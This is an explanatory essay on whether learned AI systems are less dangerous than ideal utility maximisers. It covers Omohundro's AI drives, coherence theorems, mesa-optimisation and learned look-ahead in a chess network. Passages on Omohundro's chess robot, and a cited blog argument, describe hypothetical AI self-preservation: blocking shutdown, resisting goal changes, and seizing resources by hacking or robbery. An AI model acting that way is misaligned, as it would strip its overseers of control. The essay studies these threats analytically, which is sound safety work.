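# Are learned AI systems less dangerous than ideal rational agents?

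## Ideal agents, learned programs and the argument for limited danger

The classic case for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is based on an ideal rational agent, a decision-maker that ranks all possible outcomes and always takes the action with the best expected result. If such an agent is capable enough and its ranking is slightly wrong, it has reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Engineers made existing AI systems differently, by setting up a training process that adjusted a program until it scored well. Nobody wrote down the program's goals. Such programs are *learned systems*, meaning that their behaviour comes from training or evolutionary search rather than from rules a person wrote.

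Some researchers infer that learned systems are dangerous only in narrower ways. According to this *limited-danger argument*, they may crash a car or give bad medical advice, but they won't methodically take over the world to achieve a goal. Opponents reply that capable learned systems may still become agents, and that their goals may be worse if nobody chose them.

### The ideal agent

Decision theorists call the ideal agent an *expected utility maximiser*. It attaches a number, the utility U, to every outcome that could follow from its actions. It scores each action a by adding up the utilities of the possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

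EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. For example, a chess robot's utility might be the number of games it wins. It can spend the evening at a club, where it is sure to win three games, or travel to a tournament, where it has a 50% chance of winning ten games and a 50% chance of arriving too late to play. The club scores 3 and the tournament scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot travels to the tournament.

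Expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out, and constrains only how an agent pursues the outcomes it ranks highly. When an agent makes choices in sequence, it values each branch by the best prospect it could still reach from there. A branch that closes off good prospects therefore scores badly even if it leads to nothing unpleasant, which matters a great deal for off-switches.

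The research group AI Impacts notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* that exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so no physical system fits the definition exactly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives one way to model the shortfall, in which an approximate maximiser reliably rejects the worse of two options only when the gap in expected utility exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of three games, the chess robot might go to the club as readily as to the tournament.

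### How training makes a program

Most prominent AI systems today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by *gradient descent*. They define a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on some examples, and calculate for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. They then move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

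new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

If the slope is 4 and the step size 0.1, the weight drops by 0.4. Training repeats this procedure an enormous number of times. In the first and longest phase of training a large language model (the kind of network behind ChatGPT or Claude), the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the word that came next in a human-written text. A later phase often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers or actions, and the training process scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

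*Evolutionary search* doesn't need slopes. It starts with a population of more or less random programs, scores each one, discards the worst, copies the best with random changes, and repeats this for many generations. Sipper, Azaria and colleagues report in *Designing an Evolutionary Strategizing Machine for Game Playing and Beyond* that they bred players of backgammon, chess endgames and a tank-fight simulation that could hold their own against human or human-based competitors. In another experiment, which Slashdot summarised in *Evolving Robots Learn To Prey On Each Other*, robots with a simple neural network went from uncoordinated movement to escaping predators and cooperating within a hundred generations. These results show that purposeful-looking behaviour can arise without anyone writing it, but not that evolved programs acquire an animal's survival instincts. *The Selfish Machine*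 compares AI development to domestication, because people with foresight direct the selection, and argues that the more they direct it, the less Darwinian the process becomes.

Reward, utility and policy are easy to confuse. *Reward* is a number that the training process computes and uses to change the program. Once training ends, engineers can delete the code that computes it, and the program will run as before. *Utility* is a ranking of outcomes by which an agent chooses. A *policy* is the program's mapping from each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions.

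Training on reward selects a policy. It does not make the reward the program's utility function, and the finished program may not have a utility function at all. For example, two chess programs rewarded for winning could earn identical training scores, one because it has learned which moves work in familiar positions and the other because it searches ahead for a win. The two could behave very differently in unfamiliar positions.

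### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known early argument about the ideal agent's dangers comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*. His example, which *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes most fully, is a chess-playing robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot wins no games once it is unplugged, so an onlooker can't safely assume that someone will always be able to unplug it. If, for illustration, the robot expects to win 1,000 more games while it stays on, letting the operator unplug it scores 0, while trying to block the operator with a one-in-five chance of success scores 200, so the robot tries to block the operator. An approximate maximiser that overlooks differences of three games would do the same, because the difference here is 200 games.

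Survival is an *instrumental goal*, which a system seeks because it helps achieve whatever other goals the system has. The robot therefore seeks survival even though nobody gave it that goal. The same calculation gives the robot other instrumental goals. Computing power improves its play, and money buys chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks both raise expected utility. The robot resists any attempt to change its utility function so that it also plays checkers, because it would then play less chess. It also has reason to copy itself, because losing any one copy then matters less. The utility function puts no negative weight on harm to people, so harm enters the calculation only as a means. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says a system will act on them unless something explicitly counteracts them.

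The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a similar claim about instrumental goals in *The Superintelligent Will*. He also argued for what he named the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If both claims are true, neither a harmless-sounding goal nor great intelligence makes a machine safe.

Omohundro meant all this to cover learned systems too. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said he did not care whether a system used neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. He claimed that sufficiently powerful systems end up as maximisers, wherever they begin. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without improving its position by its own standards. Competitors can exploit a cycle like that,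 so markets and natural selection put pressure on systems to lose it, but only where somebody is already exploiting it. A system that can inspect and rewrite its own code also has an incentive to remove the weaknesses nobody has found yet. A system with no such weaknesses left behaves as a maximiser, according to the expected utility theorem, though how widely the theorem applies is disputed.

That reasoning applies only to a system that can model the effects of its own actions, and such a system can make itself more rational only if it can also change itself. A chess program that considers only moves on a board can do neither. The Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems raised this objection in *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*. It argued that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess positions its designers defined, however they built the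 program, so more computing power would never lead it to consider being unplugged. The objection is sound for chess engines, but it offers much less reassurance about systems that can act in the wider world. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the successors of the first chatbots as systems that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects.

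### The argument in three premises

The limited-danger argument accepts most of what Omohundro derived and denies that it applies:

1. The strong danger claims, about resisting shutdown and seizing resources, hold for expected utility maximisers.
2. Learned programs are mostly not expected utility maximisers.
3. Systems that are not maximisers fail in narrower ways.

The argument depends on its third premise more than it seems to. The first two premises alone remove one reason for fear, but they don't establish how great the danger is.

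Taken literally, the second premise is trivial, because nothing physical maximises expected utility exactly. The argument depends on how far a system falls short. AI Impacts describes a spectrum that begins with a thermostat and ends with a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. It adds that humans may not be far along this spectrum, yet resemble maximisers closely enough to be alarming. The argument holds only if learned programs fall well short of the dangerous part of the spectrum and stay there. AI Impacts gives a possible example, a house-tidying system made of a huge number of if-then reflexes. The system reliably produces a tidy house but never looks for strange new routes to one and has no tendency to make itself more consistent.

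People who work with trained models have a practical reason to find the argument attractive. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observes that when language models misbehave, they almost always do something poorly conceived rather than pursue a clear rival goal, and a small change in the prompt's wording or the random seed makes them do something else. He expects risks closer to industrial accidents or misinformation than to a takeover. He thinks inconsistent behaviour would be visible at every stage of development, whereas a consistent agent with a subtly wrong goal could look cooperative until it turned against people. To test whether greater intelligence brings greater consistency, he asked acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, with some raters judging intelligence and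 others coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study of subjective judgements.

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) makes a more theoretical version of the argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that a language model has no single utility function, because it absorbed many conflicting human values along with human knowledge. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, he says, it chooses steps that are plausible in context, and common sense rules out feeding people into the machine. He adds that a true maximiser could not do all the computation it would need, since nobody could list every obstacle to a goal, let alone the best response to each.

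The point about plausible steps is the stronger of the two, though it depends on how the model learned. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, agrees that models trained to imitate people don't look like maximisers. It adds that newer reasoning models are also trained to optimise for correct answers, which could make their behaviour less human-like. The point about computation doesn't fully support Heylighen's conclusion, because a chess robot can notice a hand on its plug without having a complete list of obstacles.

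An opponent can deny any of the premises. Against the first, a reply posted under *Against Instrumental Convergence* holds that power is useful to any system that reasons backwards from an outcome to the steps that would produce it, even if the system has no separate utility function. Against the second, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that customers favour systems that pursue objectives without constant supervision, and that this demand turns tools into agents. Against the third, *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes that danger depends on how much a system influences its surroundings, regardless of how coherent it is.

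*Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, starts from the same fact as the limited-danger argument but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that training by trial and error will probably leave powerful systems with aims nobody intended, and that avoiding shutdown would serve most such aims if they are ambitious.

### Three meanings of "coherent"

Much of this dispute turns on whether AI systems are coherent, and the word has at least three meanings in it.

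The oldest sense is *preference consistency*, or how well a system's choices fit one ranking or utility function. The traveller who circles between Memphis, New York and Chicago lacks this consistency. The second premise relies on this sense.

The second concerns mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) took up Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis and split a model's error into bias² + variance. Bias is the part that repeats from run to run, and variance is the scatter between runs. *Error incoherence* is variance as a share of the total error. If the right answer is 100, a program that always answers 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error incoherence is 0. A program that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same total error, but it is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its error incoherence is 1.

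Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, presents the measure as a way to learn whether failures look like systematic misalignment or like a hot mess. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the measure reveals little about goals. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent although it rarely errs, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent. The objection is right about the measure by itself, because a program that always gives 110 might be pursuing 110 or might have learned the wrong sum.

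The third meaning is stamina, the ability to keep working sensibly through a long task. Researchers measure it with a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate.

A system can have any of these properties without the others. A thermostat has perfectly consistent preferences but cannot carry out long projects. A person who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples can still spend a year building a bridge. Sohl-Dickstein's raters answered a single question that covered both how well an entity's behaviour fits a fixed utility function and how far it avoids undermining itself. They disagreed widely about coherence but largely agreed about intelligence.

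## Whether capable systems must act as utility maximisers

If Omohundro was right that sufficiently powerful systems end up as expected utility maximisers, the limited-danger argument holds only until learned programs become that powerful. His claim draws on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, and on the idea that an agent that violates the theorem's conditions will throw away things it values.

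### What the theorem proves

The theorem concerns choices between *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so a certain apple is a lottery too, with one outcome at probability 1. The theorem puts four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
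- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when some fixed chance of getting Z instead hangs over both options.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when X is unlikely enough.

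An agent meets all four conditions if and only if we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The scale is arbitrary, so the utilities still describe the same agent if we double them all or add a million to each.

This result is about how compactly we can describe an agent. With ten possible outcomes, a record of its choice between every pair takes 45 entries, and there are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. If the agent meets the axioms, ten numbers are enough to work out every choice it would make. It doesn't follow that the agent has those numbers inside it, or that an agent that violates an axiom will be worse off.

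### Money pumps

The usual argument for the axioms is that breaking them leaves an agent worse off. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and will pay one cent for any swap it likes. It pays a cent to exchange the apple for a quince, another to exchange the quince for a pear, and a third to exchange the pear for an apple. It now has an apple again and is three cents poorer. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*, because a trader could repeat it until the agent ran out of money. The agent has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some available alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Here, the alternative was to keep the apple.

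Independence is less obvious than transitivity, and people often violate it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky adapts a famous experiment known as the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice requires

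U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m)

and the second requires

0.5 × U($1m) < 0.45 × U($5m)

Doubling both sides of the second line gives U($1m) < 0.9 × U($5m), which contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump with a switch. A coin flip decides whether the game happens. If it does, the player gets $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. The switch starts at A. Before the flip, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so a typical player pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the game goes ahead, A now gives a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch at A would have given the same $1 million and saved two cents.

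Inconsistent trade-offs are wasteful in much the same way. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who buys the transplant and turns down the machine could have saved more people for less. If no change in spending would save more lives within the budget, then (apart from complications with very large purchases) the administrator behaves as though a life had one consistent price, say $500,000. He may never have thought of a figure, and may find the idea repugnant, but Yudkowsky says explicitly that the argument is about outward behaviour, not psychology. A learned network could therefore behave like a maximiser even with no utility function written anywhere in its weights.

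### From money pumps to advanced AI

Yudkowsky concedes that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute, so a real machine will be inconsistent somewhere. But if a machine much more intelligent than people can't find one of its own inconsistencies, people won't find it either. To us, the machine would look as if it had consistent probabilities and utilities. He says that many results in this area point to the same mathematical structure, and that no rival to expected utility has anything like the same support.

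*Coherence theorems*, on the reference site Arbital, gives the general pattern: if an agent's behaviour can't be viewed as fitting one consistent ranking, the agent must be following dominated strategies.

Yudkowsky hedges this claim more than people who repeat it tend to. He offers expected utility as a provisional account of roughly what an advanced system would look like by default. He says his own demonstrations aren't proofs. He refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the real argument, but admits he doesn't know how to reduce the theorem to a simple example.

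### Shah: every behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepts that a superintelligent system would look like a maximiser. He denies that this is alarming, because everything looks like one. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be the history of the world so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise

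The robot scores 1 at every step and no other behaviour could score more, so it maximises this function perfectly. It also has no use for money and won't stop anyone from unplugging it. (A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would be another matter, since it would need to protect its power supply.)

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the same point with the example of a holiday. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip. The fruit trader might likewise want exactly that sequence of swaps. So if all we know about a system is that it maximises expected utility, we can't rule out any behaviour, harmless or dangerous. To do that, we would also need to know what its utility function is about.

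Shah adds an argument that I find hard to resist—

namely, that the theorem would be almost empty in a world without chance. If an agent could foresee exactly what every action would lead to, the axioms about probability would have nothing to do, and only a consistent ranking of outcomes would remain. A superintelligence would be no safer in such a world. Whatever makes it dangerous must therefore be the outcomes it ranks highly, and the theorem places no limits on those.

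He treats the worry about slightly wrong utility functions in the same way. If a function scores whole histories, a small error might be giving a 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The function could cause a catastrophe only if it were wrong about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

Shah thinks people may well build systems that pursue outcomes, but that this is a prediction about people and their training methods and needs its own evidence. He doesn't conclude that advanced AI is safe.

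One reply is to let the utility function score only *world states*, which are snapshots of the world at some moment, and not how the world got there. The fruit trader then ends in the same state it started in, minus three cents, so if it values money at all, its trades were a waste. The twitching robot's function no longer qualifies, because it scores actions and histories. Yudkowsky's examples of pizzas, fruit and hospital budgets all fit this restriction.

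Restricting preferences to snapshots gives the theorem some content again, but the restriction is an added assumption that doesn't follow from the theorem. Snapshots also leave out things people care about. A chess player who wants to win honestly cares how the final position came about, and a machine could have similar preferences.

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest a different restriction in *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper. They agree that some utility function fits any sequence of decisions, but say that general predictions about maximisers hold only for those with relatively simple utility functions. Most goals that people imagine for an AI are simple compared with human morality, so they consider the assumption fairly reasonable, though still an assumption. Simplicity does seem to distinguish the two robots. The twitching robot's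 utility function is just a list of its twitches, so nobody could use it to predict the next one. The goal "win at chess" is short, and an observer could use it to predict good moves in positions nobody has ever seen.

### Thornley: avoiding loss without maximising

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step in Yudkowsky's argument. *Let's look for coherence theorems* formulates this step as the claim that any strategy that doesn't maximise expected utility could be made strictly better. Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none of them proves it.

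Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem or in the similar theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. *Dutch book* arguments show that inconsistent probabilities lead to guaranteed losses. For example, someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will value a promise of 0.8 apples whether it lands heads or tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, and will give up a whole apple for it. But these arguments constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

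Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even though it has to do something when it faces two options, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also prefer neither, but adding a dollar to the egg may not make them prefer the egg. Thornley calls this second kind of case a *preferential gap*. No utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same number as the egg and also the same number as the egg plus a dollar.

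Gaps in an agent's preferences seem to expose it to a money pump. Suppose the agent has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for both, and the agent, having no preference, may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept that too, which leaves it with the egg but without the dollar.

Thornley's agent avoids the loss by never taking an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. By its own standards, refusing leaves it no worse off, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

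The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has passed up X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. In that case, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than X would not have passed up X.

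An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore protect itself from money pumps without becoming a maximiser. This also weakens the case for the other three axioms, because the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book gives a money pump for each axiom, assumes completeness in his arguments for them. Thornley accepts that the fruit trader's pump still counts against circular preferences, but preferences can have gaps without being circular. He thinks Omohundro missed this when trying to derive expected utility from the avoidance of losses.

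*Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game that is a problem for the claim even when the player can rank every outcome. Somebody has secretly chosen a whole number, and the player can either name a number or decline to play. Declining leads to a neutral outcome, naming the secret number leads to a bad one, and naming any other number leads to a good one. Declining isn't a dominated strategy, because any number the player names could be the secret one.

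No expected utility maximiser would decline, however. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so the player must consider some of them extremely unlikely. If the good outcome is worth 1, the bad outcome −1,000,000 and declining 0, the player can name a number with a one-in-two-million chance of being the secret one. The expected utility of playing is then about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The example needs an unlimited supply of numbers, and the post leaves open whether a game with a fixed maximum length could produce a similar one. The example also shows how undemanding the standard is. A commenter on the post points out that a player who refuses every good bet because it could conceivably lose gives up expected winnings.

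### What an agent with gaps gives up

The same discussion contains a stronger objection to Thornley's rule. In its example, someone turns down a first suitor, and every later suitor is slightly worse. The rule forbids accepting any of them, so the person ends up alone. If the person has no preference between being alone and any of the marriages, this strategy isn't dominated, but it is still a poor result for the rule. Thornley's guarantee assumed that the agent knew which offers were coming, which someone choosing among suitors usually doesn't know. The post's author adds that the rule suits games in which the player always has something they could keep until the end, but that most games aren't like this.

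Another reply treats an agent with gaps as a committee of subagents. Each member has an ordinary utility function, and the committee makes a change only if no member objects. Suppose one member cares only about money and the other only about time. One of two offers will arrive, with equal probability: the first gains $10 and costs an hour, and the second gains ten hours and costs $1. If both members keep their vetoes, the committee refuses either offer and gains nothing. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, the money member expects to gain

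0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 dollars

and the time member expects to gain 4.5 hours. By making this deal, they have in effect agreed on an exchange rate between dollars and hours, which fills the gap in the committee's preferences.

The deal gives a system with gaps a reason to close some of them, but it doesn't show that capable systems must be maximisers. Once an offer arrives, one member is worse off than it would have been with its veto, so the members need some way to hold each other to the agreement. The argument also assumes that each member is already a maximiser.

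Gaps in an agent's preferences don't make it harmless either. If money can buy time, both members of the committee want more money, and neither will veto a plan to get it. The danger depends largely on where the gaps are. An agent with a gap between being switched off today and being switched off next year has no preference that would lead it to resist shutdown, and a small bonus for staying on needn't create one. But an agent whose gap is between eggs and albums might still resist shutdown so that it could collect both.

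### A pressure toward consistency

Grace thinks Shah's argument is about the wrong question. Shah shows that a perfectly consistent agent could, logically, do nothing but twitch. But AI risk depends on how likely different kinds of behaviour are, and a consideration can change those odds without ruling any of them out.

She also distinguishes what an agent does from the preferences that produce it. In her example, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is happy to be there. The other couple is arguing, because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees.

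Her software example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It offers to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It is now paying $6 a week for something worse than the $5 membership. If the assistant's actual preferences are for a good membership and for saving money, it is defeating its own aims, although an observer could always find a utility function that fits its behaviour, such as one that values agreeing to things. The assistant therefore has a reason to change, if it can inspect and alter itself, and its developers have a similar reason to change it. If neither changes it, it may lose out to assistants that waste less.

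Grace expects this pressure to make agents more goal-directed, because a repaired agent will probably resemble the original with less internal conflict. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls is much more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing the exact sequence of trades it happened to make. Less conflict also means less wasted effort. A company with a single plan will get further than one that cycles through three chief executives with different plans and spends much of its time undoing its own work. Grace presents these as plausible hypotheses and says nobody knows how strong the pressure is, noting that humans still fail the Allais test after hundreds of thousands of years.

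AI Impacts lists several conditions for an agent to repair its own inconsistent preferences. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be spread over many preferences, and to change those preferences. The likely losses must be large enough to justify the effort. The agent must also see the losses as a reason to change. The fruit trader might not, because it approved of all three swaps and could conclude that paying three cents to get its own apple back was a good deal. AI Impacts concludes that the pressure to become consistent is real but may often be too weak to matter.

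### Whether an imperfect system would choose to change

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh divide Omohundro's thesis into a claim about what AI systems *could* do and a claim about what they *very likely would* do. They think his paper strongly supports the first, weaker claim, because each change he describes would help an AI achieve the goal it already has. For the second claim, they doubt several of the further assumptions it requires.

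One assumption is that the losses from imperfect rationality are worth fixing. People fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks, but they don't usually keep losing money to the same obvious trick. An AI that was equally good at limiting its losses would have little reason to become fully rational. It would also get only part of the benefit from trying, since exact maximisation is impossible in practice.

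A more serious problem for Omohundro is that a system could lose its values by becoming a utility maximiser. A maximiser will sacrifice anything that its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. Suppose a household robot loses about $11 a year through inconsistent shopping. It keeps the house clean, respects the family's privacy and does much else through a jumble of separate habits. If there is even a small chance that it would leave out privacy when it turned those habits into a utility function, saving $11 a year is a poor reason to try, especially if the robot doesn't understand itself well. The omission might be permanent, since the new maximiser would have no reason to restore something it no longer valued.

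The three writers accept that the incentive is stronger in a competitive environment, where others are likely to exploit any weakness. Even there, they suggest, a group of agents might agree to give up individual rationality for the sake of cohesion. They also assume that every agent that isn't a maximiser can be exploited, which Thornley disputes. If he is right, their case against Omohundro is stronger, because a system could protect itself from money pumps by adopting Thornley's rule, without changing its values.

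They test the stronger claim against human behaviour. Financial traders may come close to maximising expected money at work, but many people make no effort to become more rational, and some give up high-powered careers. A commenter on the post replies that this may be sensible for humans, who have short working lives and for whom learning takes a lot of effort, but that few AI systems would face the same constraints. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't address the worry about losing values.

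All these reasons for caution apply to a system that decides for itself whether to change. Most learned systems don't make that decision. Developers adjust their weights whether or not the change would preserve what the system values, so the developers' incentives matter more than the system's own. But developers can correct only waste that shows up in something they measure. A shopping assistant that overpays for gym memberships will soon attract complaints, while one with circular preferences about fruit could go unnoticed if one of the fruits is rarely offered.

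## Whether training produces programs that plan

A program can do well in training by storing good responses or by searching, as the two chess programs with identical training scores illustrate. A program that searches generates options, predicts where they lead and picks one that leads somewhere good. The difference matters to the limited-danger argument because Omohundro's chess robot blocks the operator only after working out what would happen if it didn't. A program that just repeats responses that scored well in training can't work that out.

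### A maze with a moved wall

Suppose a training process rewards programs for getting out of one particular maze. One program could get a perfect score by storing a direction for every square. Another could get the same score by taking a map of the maze as input, extending paths outward from its current square, dropping the paths that hit a wall and following one that reaches the exit.

Suppose someone then moves a wall to block the usual corridor. The first program keeps following its stored directions into the wall. The second program finds a detour without retraining.

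Moving a wall isn't a decisive test, because a program that always follows the left-hand wall will also get out of many altered mazes without ever comparing two routes. Researchers call rules of thumb like this *heuristics*. A big enough collection of heuristics can produce behavior that looks a lot like planning, so researchers have to look inside the program to tell the two apart.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because only its designer did any searching. This definition distinguishes some objects from others, whereas some utility function fits the behaviour of any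 object, even Shah's twitching robot.

Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that lower the loss. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimiser*. If it produces a program that also searches, they call that program a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below"). The path-extending maze program is an example. The term refers to the whole trained program and doesn't imply that a smaller agent has formed inside it.

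### When learned search pays off

Hubinger and colleagues offer theoretical reasons, not experiments, for expecting mesa-optimisers in some settings. One reason is variety. They measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate behaviours. Suppose the base optimiser can supply P bits of selection in total, and the program must cope with N situations that each need completely different behaviour. Producing a program that does x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of those bits. The rest go into tuning stored responses, which have to cover all N situations, so each situation receives

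(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits of selection. For illustration, let P be 1,000, and let a program that does 20 bits of its own searching cost 400. With two mazes to solve, pure storage supplies 1,000 / 2 = 500 bits per maze and the searching program only 600 / 2 + 20 = 320. With 100 mazes, storage supplies 10 bits per maze and the searching program 6 + 20 = 26. In this example, search wins once there are more than 20 mazes.

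Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that makes many questionable simplifications. The assumption that each situation needs completely different behaviour probably matters most. Real mazes all have corridors and dead ends, so a heuristic that helps in one often helps in another. Stored responses therefore stay competitive for longer than the formula suggests.

Training may also produce programs that plan because it tends to favour simpler programs. In a maze with 10,000 forks, a list of left and right turns takes 10,000 bits, while a path-finding procedure is the same length however long the maze is. Strong enough pressure towards short programs could produce a general maze-solver even if training used only one maze.

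Memory should help too, because a program that can save intermediate results can continue a calculation over several steps. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that training a program to predict people may favour learned search. People plan, so a program that predicts them well may need some ability to plan, which it could then use for its own outputs. This applies most obviously to language models, which learn from human writing.

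Other conditions make learned search unnecessary or hard for training to produce. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model can do it without searching. If developers penalise slow programs, training favours models whose answers are worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues also observed in 2019 that developers spent far more computation on training most models than on running them, which favours finely tuned heuristics. Gradient descent also changes a model in small steps, so it may never produce a complete search algorithm if a partial one doesn't improve performance.

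### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network on its own. The network takes in one position, passes it through 15 layers of calculation and gives a probability for every legal move. Even without the search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

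A network could play chess well by recognising patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. To find positions where patterns were unlikely to be enough, Jenner and colleagues took 900,000 puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to a square where a black pawn takes it, then delivers checkmate with a rook. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

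The researchers tested causation by changing the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes before giving an answer. Leela has a separate set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version of it, then copied one square's activations from the altered run into the original run. If this changed the answer a lot, the network was using information stored in that square's activations.

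In the tenth layer, tampering with the square where the player's move after the immediate one would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the immediate move lands, the most influential other square had a smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often passes information from the later move's landing square back to the immediate move's. They blocked that one connection, a single number among about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as a drop from 50% to 18%. They also trained a *probe*, a simple program for reading a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified the square where the player's next move would land with 92% accuracy. The same kind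 of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the accuracy wasn't due to the probe alone.

The plan in these tests covers three half-moves: the player's move, the reply and the player's next move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests and found that the network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers several lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. The amount of look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

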